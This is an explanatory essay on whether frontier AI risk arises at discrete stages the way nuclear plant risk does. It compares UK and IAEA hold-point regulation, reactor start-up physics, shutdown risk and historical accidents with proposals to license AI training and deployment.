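# Whether frontier AI risk arises at discrete stages, as nuclear plant risk does

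## What a hold point is and what it assumes about risk

Companies build, test and start up nuclear power stations in stages. Between some of those stages there is typically a hold point, where the company has to stop, show a government regulator that the next stage will be safe, and wait for permission. Two well-known hold points come before the loading of nuclear fuel and before first criticality, the moment when a reactor first sustains a chain reaction.

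Since 2023 several researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would need permission before training a very large model, releasing it, or both. The proposals borrow from the regulation of aviation and medicines as well as nuclear power. Like hold points, they work only if people can name in advance a step at which risk rises or a mistake becomes hard to undo. Nuclear regulators assume they can do this for a reactor. Whether it is possible for an AI model depends on how the model becomes more dangerous, which can happen in several ways.

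### Hold points in UK practice

The UK is a convenient example because a few short legal conditions establish most of its hold-point system. To run a reactor, an organisation needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's statutory nuclear regulator. The licence covers the whole life of the site and comes with 36 standard licence conditions (LCs). Most of these set goals and leave the licensee to make its own arrangements for meeting them.

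The licence itself permits little. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the regulator can grant one well before construction starts, and before the licensee has written the safety report needed for construction. ONR controls the dangerous parts later, through hold points. It typically sets these at the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, at commissioning (including the arrival of nuclear fuel on site), at the start of operation, and at later changes that could affect safety. To get past a hold point, the licensee usually submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the proposed activity is safe enough. ONR assesses the case and gives permission if it is adequate. This style of regulation, in which named activities may not start until the regulator agrees, is called permissioning. The details may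 change, since the government is still responding to a taskforce that recommended wide-ranging reforms in November 2025.

LC21 shows the mechanism most clearly. It governs commissioning, the testing that turns an installed plant into a working one. The licensee must divide commissioning into stages where appropriate, and ONR may then forbid the licensee to begin commissioning, or to move from one stage to the next, "without the consent of ONR". A suitably qualified person must control and witness the tests and assess the results, and the licensee must keep full records of them. Nobody may operate the plant, except to commission it, until the appropriate stage is complete and the licensee has considered a report on that stage and a safety case that covers the modifications made since construction began.

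ONR's *LC21*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, gives an example of a staged programme that runs from inactive commissioning, without radioactive material, through "trace active" to fully active. Before the active stage, inspectors look for tested emergency arrangements and answers to outstanding technical queries. The licensee also has to identify which aspects of safety an inactive test cannot demonstrate. The aim is to learn as much as possible while failures have minor consequences, and to state what remains unknown. Licence condition LC21 belongs to a group that controls change, along with LC19 for construction, LC20 for modifications to a plant still under construction, LC22 for modifications and experiments on an existing plant, and LC35 for decommissioning.

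ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of power that ONR can use to impose a hold point, primary and derived. The six primary powers are written into the licence conditions themselves, and include the power to withhold consent under LC21. A licensee that fails to comply with a primary power commits an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

Derived powers come from the licensee's own arrangements for complying with its licence conditions, in which it undertakes to stop at certain points until ONR agrees that it may go on. ONR says these undertakings have "no statutory basis". It often prefers derived powers anyway, because primary powers can be inflexible and the licensee can update a derived power as circumstances change. ONR can release a minor hold point of this kind by email or in meeting minutes. If the licensee ignores a decision made under a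 derived power, ONR considers using a primary one.

People can easily overlook that last step when they apply the idea to AI. A company that promises in its own safety policy to stop at a certain level of dangerous capability has created a gate, a decision point that works like a hold point. The gate looks much like a derived power, but a derived power is backed by a licence. Without a licence, the company faces no comparable consequence if it changes its mind.

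### Why regulators stop a project where they do

Regulators use hold points especially when later activities "are irreversible and/or make verification difficult", according to *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards. For example, once a builder has poured concrete, an inspector can no longer see the steel inside it.

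The IAEA separates hold points from witness points, where the regulator wants to watch an activity but need not approve it before the next one begins. An emergency exercise is a typical witness point. Its list of activities that usually attract one or the other contains six items:

- the first nuclear concrete
- pressure tests of the primary circuit and the containment
- functional tests of the safety systems and the plant
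- fuel loading
- first criticality
- the stepwise increase of reactor power

The first three can take place before there is any fuel in the reactor, so the regulator is stopping the project when there is no present or imminent radiological danger. ONR says that although construction, installation and inactive commissioning may pose no immediate nuclear hazard, it may still want control over them to prevent "the foreclosure of options". It wants to judge early whether the licensee will have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable by the time the hazard becomes real. It also wants to avoid "reverse" risk arguments, in which, roughly, a licensee argues that correcting a fault would now do more harm than leaving it.

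Some hold points therefore come before a hazard arises, and others come before a mistake can be built in. Preventing a built-in mistake could justify a hold point even if risk does not jump at that stage, and this is probably the better way to understand proposals to require permission before an AI model exists.

### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values. Smith (2024) observes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the model has no capabilities at that point. In pre-training, the developer uses thousands of specialised chips to train the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at a simple task, usually predicting the next word or piece of a word. This takes months for the largest models. In post-training, the developer trains the model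 further on smaller sets of data and on human judgements of its answers, so that it becomes useful as an assistant and refuses some harmful requests.

The developer also tests the model. Some tests measure specific dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or computer intrusion. In others, known as red-teaming, people try to provoke the model into behaving badly. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company that built it. Release means giving outsiders access, either through a service the developer controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download (open weights). After release, other people use the model and alter it. They may train it further, connect it to tools and other software, or find better ways of asking it for things.

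Real development is less orderly than this sequence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that before wide deployment, developers often use models internally, deploy them on a smaller scale and have crowdworkers test them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A reactor cannot reach criticality before it has fuel, but no similar physical constraint prevents a developer from using a half-tested model internally or returning to post-training after release.

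### Who has proposed staged permission for AI

Five fairly representative proposals from 2023 and 2024 all put a gate at release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, which the developer would keep only while it met safety standards. They call this "permissioning" and compare it to the regulation of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They say licensing would suit only the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk.

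In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) borrow the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and apply it to "go/no go" decisions, with deployment as their main example. The developer would write the case, an internal or external reviewer would examine it, and a board or regulator would decide. Buhl and colleagues concede that critics think safety cases give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The nuclear industry therefore offers long experience with safety cases, but not proof that they work.

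The proposals differ more over what should happen before training. Anderljung and colleagues say a development licence might complement the deployment licence, because thieves could steal a model or insiders could leak it before release, and because a company might use a model to develop products without ever releasing it widely. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, goes further and describes three successive licences. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. He also allows for simpler designs, such as a single licence whose terms cover the whole process. Nuclear law varies in the same way. Some countries issue a licence for each stage, some combine stages, and the UK issues one lifetime licence with permissions along the way.

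Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how regulation of training runs could be introduced gradually. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs above a threshold of computing power, for which he cites 10^26 arithmetic operations as the emerging standard. Later they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, which he compares with the safety cases for nuclear plants, and eventually they might need approval in advance. A separate "release gate" would come after testing. The first gate uses computing power as a proxy for capability. Regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it.

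The most detailed scheme is *Certified Safe* (2024), which is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need a Training Authorization before starting a training run above a computing threshold, and its application would include estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator would monitor the training, and during it the regulator and developer would draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment and a set of experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful use, with instructions for continued safety.

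These schemes are less consistent about where internal deployment fits. Anderljung and colleagues mention internal use as a reason for regulating development. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the ways a developer might evade the rules. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases could inform decisions about internal deployment. After release, the proposals rely mostly on continuing duties. Smith, for instance, would have licensees monitor their models' inputs and outputs, because he thinks many models will probably show new capabilities or weaknesses that testing missed.

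### Five conditions for an effective hold point

The nuclear documents describe how to run a hold point but contain little about when one would fail. The five conditions below are an answer inferred from what ONR and the IAEA require of licensees. Neither body presents them as a list.

1. The hazard is small before the step. A stopped project has to be a safe place to wait. ONR typically advises licensees to allow three months for a permission, and a reactor without fuel can stand idle for that long without exposing its neighbours to radiation. If most of the hazard has already arrived, a refusal leaves people exposed to it and the gate has come too late. Hold points on concrete meet this condition trivially, since there is no radiological hazard on either side of them.

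2. The step is an event with a date. The IAEA wants regulators to tell licensees about hold points as early as possible, so that they can plan around them, and this only makes sense if both sides will recognise the moment when it comes. Gradual change is not necessarily fatal here. Reactor power can rise continuously, and regulators deal with that by cutting the rise into steps. They can do so because the operator controls the power level and can keep it steady while someone checks the results. If a quantity creeps upwards and nobody can hold it still, there is nowhere to put the gate.

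3. One licensee decides whether to take the step. The IAEA assumes that the same organisation holds the licence through every stage, and its safety principles forbid that organisation to delegate its prime responsibility for safety. Regulators usually deal with contractors through the licensee. In the UK, a company that takes over a site has to obtain a licence of its own, because the old one is not transferable. An order to stop works when there is a single recipient who is able to obey it. Smith's example already needs two licensees, Microsoft and OpenAI, although a regulator could manage two. Open weights are a much harder case, because anyone who has downloaded the model can take the next step without asking.

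4. Evidence gathered before the step predicts behaviour after it. Under LC21, tests at each stage confirm or correct the claims in the safety case, and the plant should not go beyond what that case justifies. ONR even lets a licensee rely, with justification, on tests that engineers have carried out only on the first plant of a given design. That is reasonable if later plants behave like the first. The corresponding confidence was missing from the AI proposals when their authors wrote them. Smith described the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy, and *Certified Safe* counts the creation of reliable experiments among its five main challenges. A gate can be perfectly placed and strictly enforced and still let the wrong models through, if the tests behind it measure the wrong thing.

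5. After the step, the system changes only through acts that the licensee controls. Nuclear licences commonly require a procedure for controlling modifications, with the regulator's prior approval for those significant to safety. Licensees must also keep the design, the physical plant and the paperwork consistent with one another. This condition is an idealisation even for reactors, because equipment ages whether or not anybody touches it, and regulators have other tools for that. But a member of the public cannot add a pump. Users of a released AI model can do something close to it: Anderljung and colleagues describe how further training, new tools and better prompts can raise what a model can do after deployment. Buhl and colleagues build a partial answer into their illustrative safety case. It allows a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and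 for further training on the order of a tenth of the original computing power. Once the gains exceed that margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. This is a hold point that depends on a measurement where LC21 depends on an event, and it works only if somebody keeps measuring what the model can do in other people's hands.

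## How hazard enters a reactor

Regulators developed hold points for plants like nuclear reactors, so a reactor should be the easiest test of the five conditions. The six usual hold points run from the first concrete to full power. The first three involve no radiological hazard. A small hazard appears when fuel arrives and is loaded into the core, and the chain reaction adds another. Most of the dangerous material builds up only once the reactor is running at power.

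### Building and testing without fuel

The first nuclear concrete goes into the foundations of buildings that matter to safety. Before and after the pour, the hazards are those of any large construction site. The regulator checks whether the ground, the steel reinforcement and the builder's organisation are ready. According to the IAEA, some regulators start earlier by inspecting major components at the factory before the manufacturer may ship them.

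The pressure tests cover two barriers. The primary circuit is the closed loop of pipes and vessels that carries coolant through the core, and the containment is the thick-walled building around it, which must hold in radioactive material if the circuit breaks. Engineers put each under high pressure and check for leaks and distortion. A failure during the tests could injure workers but could not release radioactive material. A pass shows that the barriers are strong and tight when new, but not how well they will withstand decades of heat and radiation.

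Functional tests start with the pumps, valves, electrical supplies and instruments while the plant is cold. In the hot tests that follow, the main coolant pumps drive water round the loop, which warms it until the plant reaches operating temperature and pressure without any nuclear heat. Engineers check that the cooling systems remove heat, that the pipes expand as predicted and that the instruments work when hot. According to the IAEA's *Commissioning Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants*, engineers arrange the tests so that passing one makes the next one safe to perform. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, usually sends its own reviewers after the hot tests. Its *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) places the visit one or two months before the first fuel goes in.

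These tests have known limitations. According to ONR's advice on control systems, summarised in the IAEA guidelines, engineers sometimes have to feed in dummy signals or hold relays closed because the rest of the plant is not ready. Systems often behave differently once everything is running. Some equipment runs well for a few minutes but fails after running for hours. Software needs the widest range of tests, since it tends to be more complex than hardware and is much more likely to contain design errors.

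### Fuel arrives and goes into the core

The IAEA describes the delivery of fresh fuel as "a significant change in risk" and treats it as a major hold point, although it is not among the usual six. The licensee must show that it can store and handle the fuel safely and that its security and emergency arrangements are in place. In the United Arab Emirates, the construction licences for the Barakah plant allowed testing without fuel but prohibited the licensee from possessing any nuclear material.

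Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive. Most of it is uranium-238, which has a half-life (the time in which half the atoms decay) of about 4.5 billion years. Most of the rest is uranium-235, with a half-life of about 700 million years. Atoms that decay this slowly give off little radiation in any given second. The World Nuclear Association's *Transport of Radioactive Material* calls fresh fuel "mildly radioactive", and *Transporting Nuclear Fuel Assemblies*, from ENEC, the company behind Barakah, says that new assemblies need no special shielding for road transport. Used fuel is highly radioactive and does need special shielding.

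Enriching uranium creates a new hazard, because the fuel might start a chain reaction by accident. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235. According to the World Nuclear Association, people must handle enriched uranium differently from natural uranium because it is fissile, meaning it can sustain a chain reaction.

Loading brings this material together inside the reactor vessel, which changes what could go wrong far more than it changes the amount of radioactivity on the site. Before loading starts, the licensee must have finished the non-nuclear tests, particularly those of the cooling, control and safety systems, and given the regulator a preliminary decommissioning plan. Trained staff then load the fuel in a fixed pattern, following a written procedure. They keep the core subcritical (unable to sustain a chain reaction) throughout and compare their measurements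 with predictions. Subcritical tests then show how coolant flows through a core with real fuel in it, and whether the control systems and core instruments work.

### The first chain reaction and the rise to full power

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Physicists write k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. At exactly 1 the reactor is critical and its power holds steady, and above 1 the power grows. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons emerge after a delay of up to a minute or so, but they slow the growth enough for people and machines to control it, as long as k stays very close to 1.

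Before first criticality, the main hazard is an accidental chain reaction. Afterwards, the operators sustain a chain reaction deliberately, and it could in principle run faster than intended. They therefore confirm that the automatic shutdown systems work before they approach criticality, and they approach it slowly, checking their estimate of the point at which it will occur. If the reactor goes critical at the predicted point, this is good evidence that their model of the core is right. They then run tests at low power to compare the core's physical properties with the design values.

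The IAEA points out that nuclear testing of a reactor is irreversible once it begins, because it irradiates some material. The amount is tiny at first, since a reactor can be critical at a very small fraction of its full power.

The last of the usual hold points is a series of holds, in which the operators raise the power in steps over several days and test the plant at each level. They may shut the reactor down suddenly, or cut the electrical load to see whether the plant settles safely. The tests at each step show that the plant behaves as designed at that power and support the decision to go higher. Each increase in power also makes the reactor produce radioactive material faster.

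### How the dangerous material builds up

Fission splits a nucleus into two lighter nuclei, called fission products. Most have too many neutrons to be stable, so they decay, often quickly, and emit radiation. Iodine-131 and caesium-137 matter especially because both can escape from badly overheated fuel. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, while caesium can contaminate land for decades.

Consider a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity. If it starts with fresh fuel and runs at constant power, the activity of a given fission product is approximately:

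A(t) = F·Y·(1 − e^(−λt))

- A(t) is the activity at time t, in becquerels (decays per second).
- F is the number of fissions per second.
- Y is the yield, the average number of atoms of the product that each fission creates, including those that form when other fission products decay.
- λ is the decay constant, the fraction of the atoms that decays per unit of time. It equals 0.693 divided by the half-life.
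- t is the time the reactor has spent at power.

In the formula, fission creates F·Y atoms every second, while the atoms already present decay in proportion to their number. The stock grows until decay matches production, when activity reaches its maximum, F·Y.

*Reactor Operation Summary*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives the average energy of a fission as 200 million electronvolts, or about 3.2 × 10^−11 joules. Dividing 3,000 megawatts by that energy gives F ≈ 9.4 × 10^19 fissions per second.

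Iodine-131 has a yield of about 0.029 and a half-life of 8 days, so its ceiling is about 2.7 × 10^18 becquerels. In *IRDFF-II*, a library of nuclear data, Trkov gives caesium-137 a yield of 0.0609 from uranium-235. Its half-life is about 30 years and its ceiling is about 5.7 × 10^18 becquerels. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, and the plutonium also splits, but its caesium-137 yield of 0.0658 is close enough to uranium's that the estimate barely changes.

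| Time at full power | Iodine-131 (10^15 becquerels) | Caesium-137 (10^15 becquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 220 | 0.4 |
| 8 days | 1,400 | 3 |
| 30 days | 2,500 | 11 |
| 1 year | 2,700 | 130 |
| 3 years | 2,700 | 380 |

On the same scale, a full core of fresh uranium for a reactor of this size comes to roughly 0.01. Iodine reaches half its ceiling in 8 days and almost all of it within two months. Caesium is still growing nearly in proportion to time after three years. It never gets close to its ceiling because operators replace part of the fuel every year or two, and the used fuel takes its caesium with it.

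The fission products also keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat is why a reactor needs cooling even when it is off. DOE puts it at about 5% of full power or a little more just after shutdown, Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* at roughly 7%, and Touran (2011) at 6 to 7%, falling below 1% within a day. For the example reactor, 6 to 7% is 180 to 210 megawatts. A standard rule of thumb, the Way–Wigner approximation, gives about 0.5% one day after shutdown if the reactor has been running for a few years. That is still 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

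Decay heat depends on the reactor's operating history. If the same reactor had run for only a day before shutting down, the rule of thumb would put its decay heat a day later at less than 0.1% of full power.

Hazard enters a reactor at a discrete point, when the chain reaction first sustains itself, and then grows gradually. Before that point, the reactor contains almost no fission products. Afterwards they build up, over weeks for iodine and years for caesium, along a curve that engineers can calculate before the reactor first runs.

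### Why some hold points come before the hazard

ONR uses early hold points, such as those on concrete and pressure tests, to keep safer options open, not because a hazard enters the reactor at those stages.

UK law requires a licensee to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which roughly means that it must make an improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The cost of the same improvement can rise greatly during a project. Suppose a pipe runs where nobody can easily inspect its welds. Moving it on the drawings costs very little. Once the walls are up, builders would have to cut through concrete, and after the reactor has run for a few years, the workers who moved the pipe would receive a dose of radiation. At that stage the licensee could argue, perhaps correctly, that moving the pipe would do more harm than good. An early hold point is a chance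 to make the licensee move the pipe while the argument for leaving it is still weak.

ONR tells its inspectors that early contact is particularly useful if they suspect that a licensee will close off options, depart from good practice, try something novel or compare too few alternatives. It also warns them against starting too early or meeting too often, because this can compromise its independence and a licensee may wrongly assume that ONR has accepted an immature draft.

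### Whether a reactor meets the five conditions

The hazard is small before fuel loading and before first criticality, so a licensee that does not get permission can wait safely. Waiting is less safe once the power is rising. After a week at a quarter of full power, the example reactor would hold about a ninth of its maximum iodine-131, but less than a five-hundredth of the caesium-137 it would hold after three years. If the regulator refused the next step, the operators could hold the power steady or shut down, but either way they would have to keep cooling the core.

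Each step also has a definite date, partly because regulators choose events that are easy to identify, such as the loading of the first fuel assembly into the core. The IAEA admits that the end of construction is difficult to define precisely, since engineers may be testing some systems while builders are still installing others. A single licensee decides whether to take each step. Contractors may run many of the tests, but the licensee has to review and approve their work.

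Evidence gathered before a step predicts normal operation well, because the physics is well understood and each stage checks the predictions for the next. The evidence is weaker for accidents, because engineers simulate abnormal conditions only where this would not endanger people or equipment. For the worst accidents, the safety case has to rely mostly on analysis.

A reactor does not strictly meet the remaining condition, that the system changes after the step only through acts the licensee controls, because caesium accumulates without anybody modifying the plant. But the licensee controls the power level and how long the fuel stays in the core, which largely determine how much caesium accumulates. Designers can therefore size the cooling and containment for the most radioactive core the plant will ever hold, and the regulator can review their calculations before any fuel is loaded. A one-time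 approval can cover a hazard that grows for years afterwards if somebody can reliably predict beforehand the most it will grow.

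## Nuclear risk after a plant has started

Before a reactor is fuelled, engineers can calculate how its stock of radioactive material will grow. The chance that some of it will escape is much harder to predict, because it depends on which pumps and generators are working, what the staff are doing and how worn the plant is, all of which change many times in the decades after commissioning. So the assumption behind hold points is only partly true, even of nuclear plants. Risk arises at steps that a regulator can name in advance, but it keeps changing afterwards.

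### How engineers estimate the risk

The usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which the fuel overheats badly enough to suffer severe damage. Such accidents are too rare to count at any one plant, so engineers estimate the figure with a model called a probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides these models into three levels. Level 1 covers how the plant and its operators respond when something goes wrong, and it produces the core damage frequency. Level 2 adds the behaviour of the containment, and Level 3 the harm to people outside. In simplified form, the Level 1 calculation is:

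Core damage frequency = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

- fᵢ is the number of times per year that initiating event i happens on average, such as a power cut or a broken pipe.
- pᵢ is the probability that the plant's systems and operators then fail to prevent core damage.
- Σ means the sum over all the initiating events in the model.

*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025) models one reactor at a two-reactor US plant during shutdown. In one of its initiating events, operators drain too much water from the reactor while preparing to refuel it. They start draining the reactor 0.59 times a year on average and drain too much with a probability of 0.0041, so the event happens about 0.0024 times a year. It adds 1.2 × 10^−6 a year to the core damage frequency, which implies that roughly one such mistake in 2,000 would damage the core.

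### Risk while the reactor is shut down

Operators shut a power reactor down every year or two to refuel and maintain it, but they still have to remove its decay heat. Wood and colleagues estimated that the plant, as it stood in 2012, had a core damage frequency from internal events during shutdown of 1.3 × 10^−5 a year, or about one accident in 80,000 years. Internal events are mostly equipment faults, operator errors and losses of power, and don't include fires, floods or earthquakes.

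Nearly 70% of this risk comes from losing grid power. A reactor that is off generates no power, so without the grid its cooling pumps depend on backup supplies such as diesel generators. Some of these are often out of service for maintenance, and in several stages of a shutdown the plant has only one set of emergency power equipment available.

About 45% of the risk arises while the space above the open reactor is flooded so that staff can move fuel safely. An accident would develop slowly in this state because there is so much water to heat, but the plant stays in it for a long time with a lot of equipment out of service. Nearly a fifth comes from mid-loop operation, when operators drain the coolant until the main pipes are only about half full. If cooling fails then, the water soon boils, and operators have little time to work out what is wrong and respond. They could reduce the risk by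 draining the coolant later or removing the fuel first, but either might lengthen the shutdown.

For the same plant at power, NRC staff estimated a core damage frequency of 6.4 × 10^−5 per year of running. *PCSR* (EDF and AREVA, 2012) is the safety report for the EPR, a French reactor design now under construction in England. It attributes 90% of the core damage frequency to power operation and 10% to shutdown, which takes up about 4% of the year. The last column below divides each contribution by the share of the year that the reactor spends in that state.

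| Reactor and state | Share of the year | Contribution to core damage frequency (per year) | Frequency if the state lasted all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plant, at power | 93% | 6.0 × 10^−5 | 6.4 × 10^−5 |
| US plant, shut down | 7% | 1.25 × 10^−5 | 1.8 × 10^−4 |
| UK EPR, at power | 96% | 6.4 × 10^−7 | 6.6 × 10^−7 |
| UK EPR, shut down | 4% | 7.2 × 10^−8 | 1.8 × 10^−6 |

Most of the annual risk arises while the reactor is at power, because it runs for most of the year. Hour for hour, however, both reactors are nearly three times as likely to suffer core damage when they are shut down. EDF and AREVA say there is "no significant difference" in hourly risk between the two states, perhaps because a factor of three is small for such an estimate. The table does not show that the EPR is a hundred times safer than the US plant. The EPR figures describe a design before any reactor of that type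 had started up, and they include fires, floods and some external hazards that the US figures leave out.

The hazard shrinks during a shutdown as iodine-131 decays and the fuel cools, but the chance of an accident per hour rises. The IAEA's *Safety analysis of nuclear power plants during low power and shutdown conditions* (1998) lists several reasons. Some safety systems may not start automatically, instruments may be off, and both the coolant circuit and the containment may be open. Many people are also working on the plant, and the operators may not realise how vulnerable it is because they think of a shutdown as safe.

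An open containment greatly increases the risk to people living nearby. In the US study, the risk that someone living within about a mile of the site dies soon after an accident is tiny whether the plant is running or shut down, but the weeks of shutdown contribute about four times as much to it as the rest of the year. Roughly 80% of the shutdown contribution comes from accidents in which operators fail to close a large containment hatch after a power loss.

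*Proposed Staff Plan for Low Power and Shutdown Risk Analysis Research* (Travers, 2000) reports that safety systems were needed to prevent core damage in numerous events at US plants during shutdown. These include a loss of cooling at Diablo Canyon in 1987 and an accidental draining at Wolf Creek in 1994. NRC staff estimated that once such an event had begun, the chance of core damage was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

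The NRC's study is a draft about one plant, with data from 2012, and the agency warns that staff simplified parts of it. The shutdown model leaves out fires, floods, earthquakes and leaks from the seals of the main coolant pumps. In an updated version, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency is nearly 12 times the 5th. The factor of three could easily be wrong for another plant, and it is an average over shutdown states that differ widely.

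Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that a project is safe while it is stopped. A regulator that refuses to let a reactor restart may be keeping the plant in the state where an accident is more likely per hour. The rise in risk is at least easy to anticipate, because the licensee decides when to shut down and plans the work in advance.

### Where three major accidents fall in a plant's life

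All three accidents happened after the reactors had entered service. Three accidents are too few to show when plants are most dangerous, but they show what start-up controls can miss.

Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial operation for three months when its core partly melted in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean it was closed. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

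Commissioning could have caught some of this. A test could have shown that the light indicated the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. This was six months before the first chain reaction at Three Mile Island 2, so a regulator could have required the licensee to explain, before starting up, what it had learned from the incident. But no start-up test could have guaranteed that the valve would close every time for the next 40 years.

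Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, a little over two years after it first supplied electricity. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They ran the reactor at much lower power than the test plan required and withdrew most of its control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite sections at the ends of the rods displaced water and briefly strengthened the chain reaction in part of the core.

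Engineers had seen that effect in 1983 during start-up tests at Ignalina, a plant of the same general type in Lithuania. Commissioning had therefore exposed one of the design flaws behind the accident, and a regulator with real independence could have refused to let any such reactor run until the designers fixed it. But commissioning could not control a test that staff carried out years later, with the reactor in a state its designers had never intended.

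The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, in March 2011 had entered service between 1971 and 1976. They shut down automatically when an earthquake struck and cut the plant off from the grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators and the electrical equipment. Cooling failed, and decay heat melted the fuel.

Start-up tests would have shown that the generators worked when dry. Reviewers at a hold point before construction could have questioned the designers' assumption that a tsunami would reach only about 3 metres, but much of the evidence against it came later. In 2008, the plant's owner calculated that a wave might exceed 15 metres, but had not raised the defences by the time of the accident. The plant had changed little since 1971, but the site looked more dangerous in 2008 because people knew more about it.

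Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), also at the NRC, note that accidents such as Fukushima naturally lead people to ask whether risk models are still useful now that there is real experience to use. That experience has also changed the models' results, and risk can fall as well as rise long after commissioning. After Fukushima, the NRC required US plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and the plants added portable pumps and generators. Wood and colleagues estimate that this equipment, together with a way of running a steam-driven pump without electricity, halves the shutdown core damage frequency at their plant.

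### A hazard that grows with age

Eight of the UK's nine operating power reactors are advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), according to *The United Kingdom’s Tenth National Report* (2026) from the government's energy department, DESNZ. Their cores consist of thousands of graphite bricks, which slow the neutrons. The bricks lock together with keys and form the channels that hold the fuel and control rods.

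Years of radiation change the bricks' size and strength. The bricks shrink at first, but later the inner part begins to swell while the outer part is still shrinking. This stretches the outside until cracks start at the corners of the slots that hold the keys. Engineers call this keyway root cracking, and ONR (2024) says it is known to occur late in a reactor's life. ONR told Power Magazine that it typically determines when most AGRs must close for good, because it can spread to many bricks and interfere with the control rods and fuel handling.

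EDF, which runs the reactors, expected cracking but has sometimes misjudged its pace. At Torness in Scotland, cracks that might produce debris and obstruct cooling were expected six years sooner than EDF first thought, according to The Ferret's *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running*. Hunterston B closed in January 2022, more than a year early, after inspections led to an estimate of 586 cracks in its two reactors, The Ferret also reported. After favourable inspection results at Heysham 1 and Hartlepool, however, EDF extended both stations' lives by a year to March 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Further life extension of two UK nuclear power stations*.

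A hold point at first criticality would be of little use against cracking, since the graphite bricks are still sound then. Regulators can still set hold points for later, as the graphite gradually deteriorates. ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024) covers a safety case for running Heysham 2 and Torness with keyway root cracks beyond a core burn-up of 16.5 terawatt-days. Burn-up measures how much heat a core has produced, and therefore roughly how much radiation the graphite has received. It rises only while the reactor runs, so the licensee can shut the reactor down at a chosen value until the regulator decides. Choosing a sensible value is harder. In *Seal Ring Groove Wall Debris*, ONR reports EDF's claim that the cracking is understood and predictable, but adds that inspections can still reveal unexpected behaviour.

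### A hazard that operators came to understand in service

Graphite caused a different problem at Windscale, in north-west England, where two reactors made plutonium for British nuclear weapons from the early 1950s. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of position, and in fairly cool graphite the displaced atoms store energy. If the graphite warms up enough, the atoms move back and release the energy as heat. The physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted that neutrons would disturb graphite in this way, but the British operators learned how the stored energy behaved mainly by running the reactors. In 1952 they saw temperature rises that they could not at first explain, and traced them to energy escaping from the graphite.

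They responded by heating the core from time to time to release the energy in a controlled way. In October 1957, during one of these operations, fuel in one of the reactors overheated and caught fire. Radioactive iodine escaped, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland.

Nobody could have found the problem by testing the reactor when it was new, because fresh graphite has no such energy to release. But each heating was scheduled in advance, so a regulator could have demanded better instruments and a proper safety case before allowing it. Britain had no independent nuclear inspectorate until the government set one up after the fire.

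### The licence conditions for an operating plant

Modern UK site licences contain several conditions for risks of this sort. The wording below comes from ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017).

LC28 covers examination, inspection, maintenance and testing. The licensee must draw up a maintenance schedule for each plant and keep to its intervals, unless ONR agrees to extend one. Suitably qualified people must do the work according to written instructions. If they find anything that might affect safety, they must tell the licensee immediately, and the licensee must act on it and investigate. LC28 is the condition that most directly concerns graphite cracking. It works only if people can reach the part being inspected, or at least a representative sample of it, and the licensee deals with what they find.

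That follow-up can fail. In November 2023, four of the eight machines that circulate cooling gas through a reactor at Torness did not start properly after a shutdown. The other four kept the reactor cool. DESNZ reports that a similar event had happened earlier in the year, and that the licensee had been slow to carry out the corrective actions.

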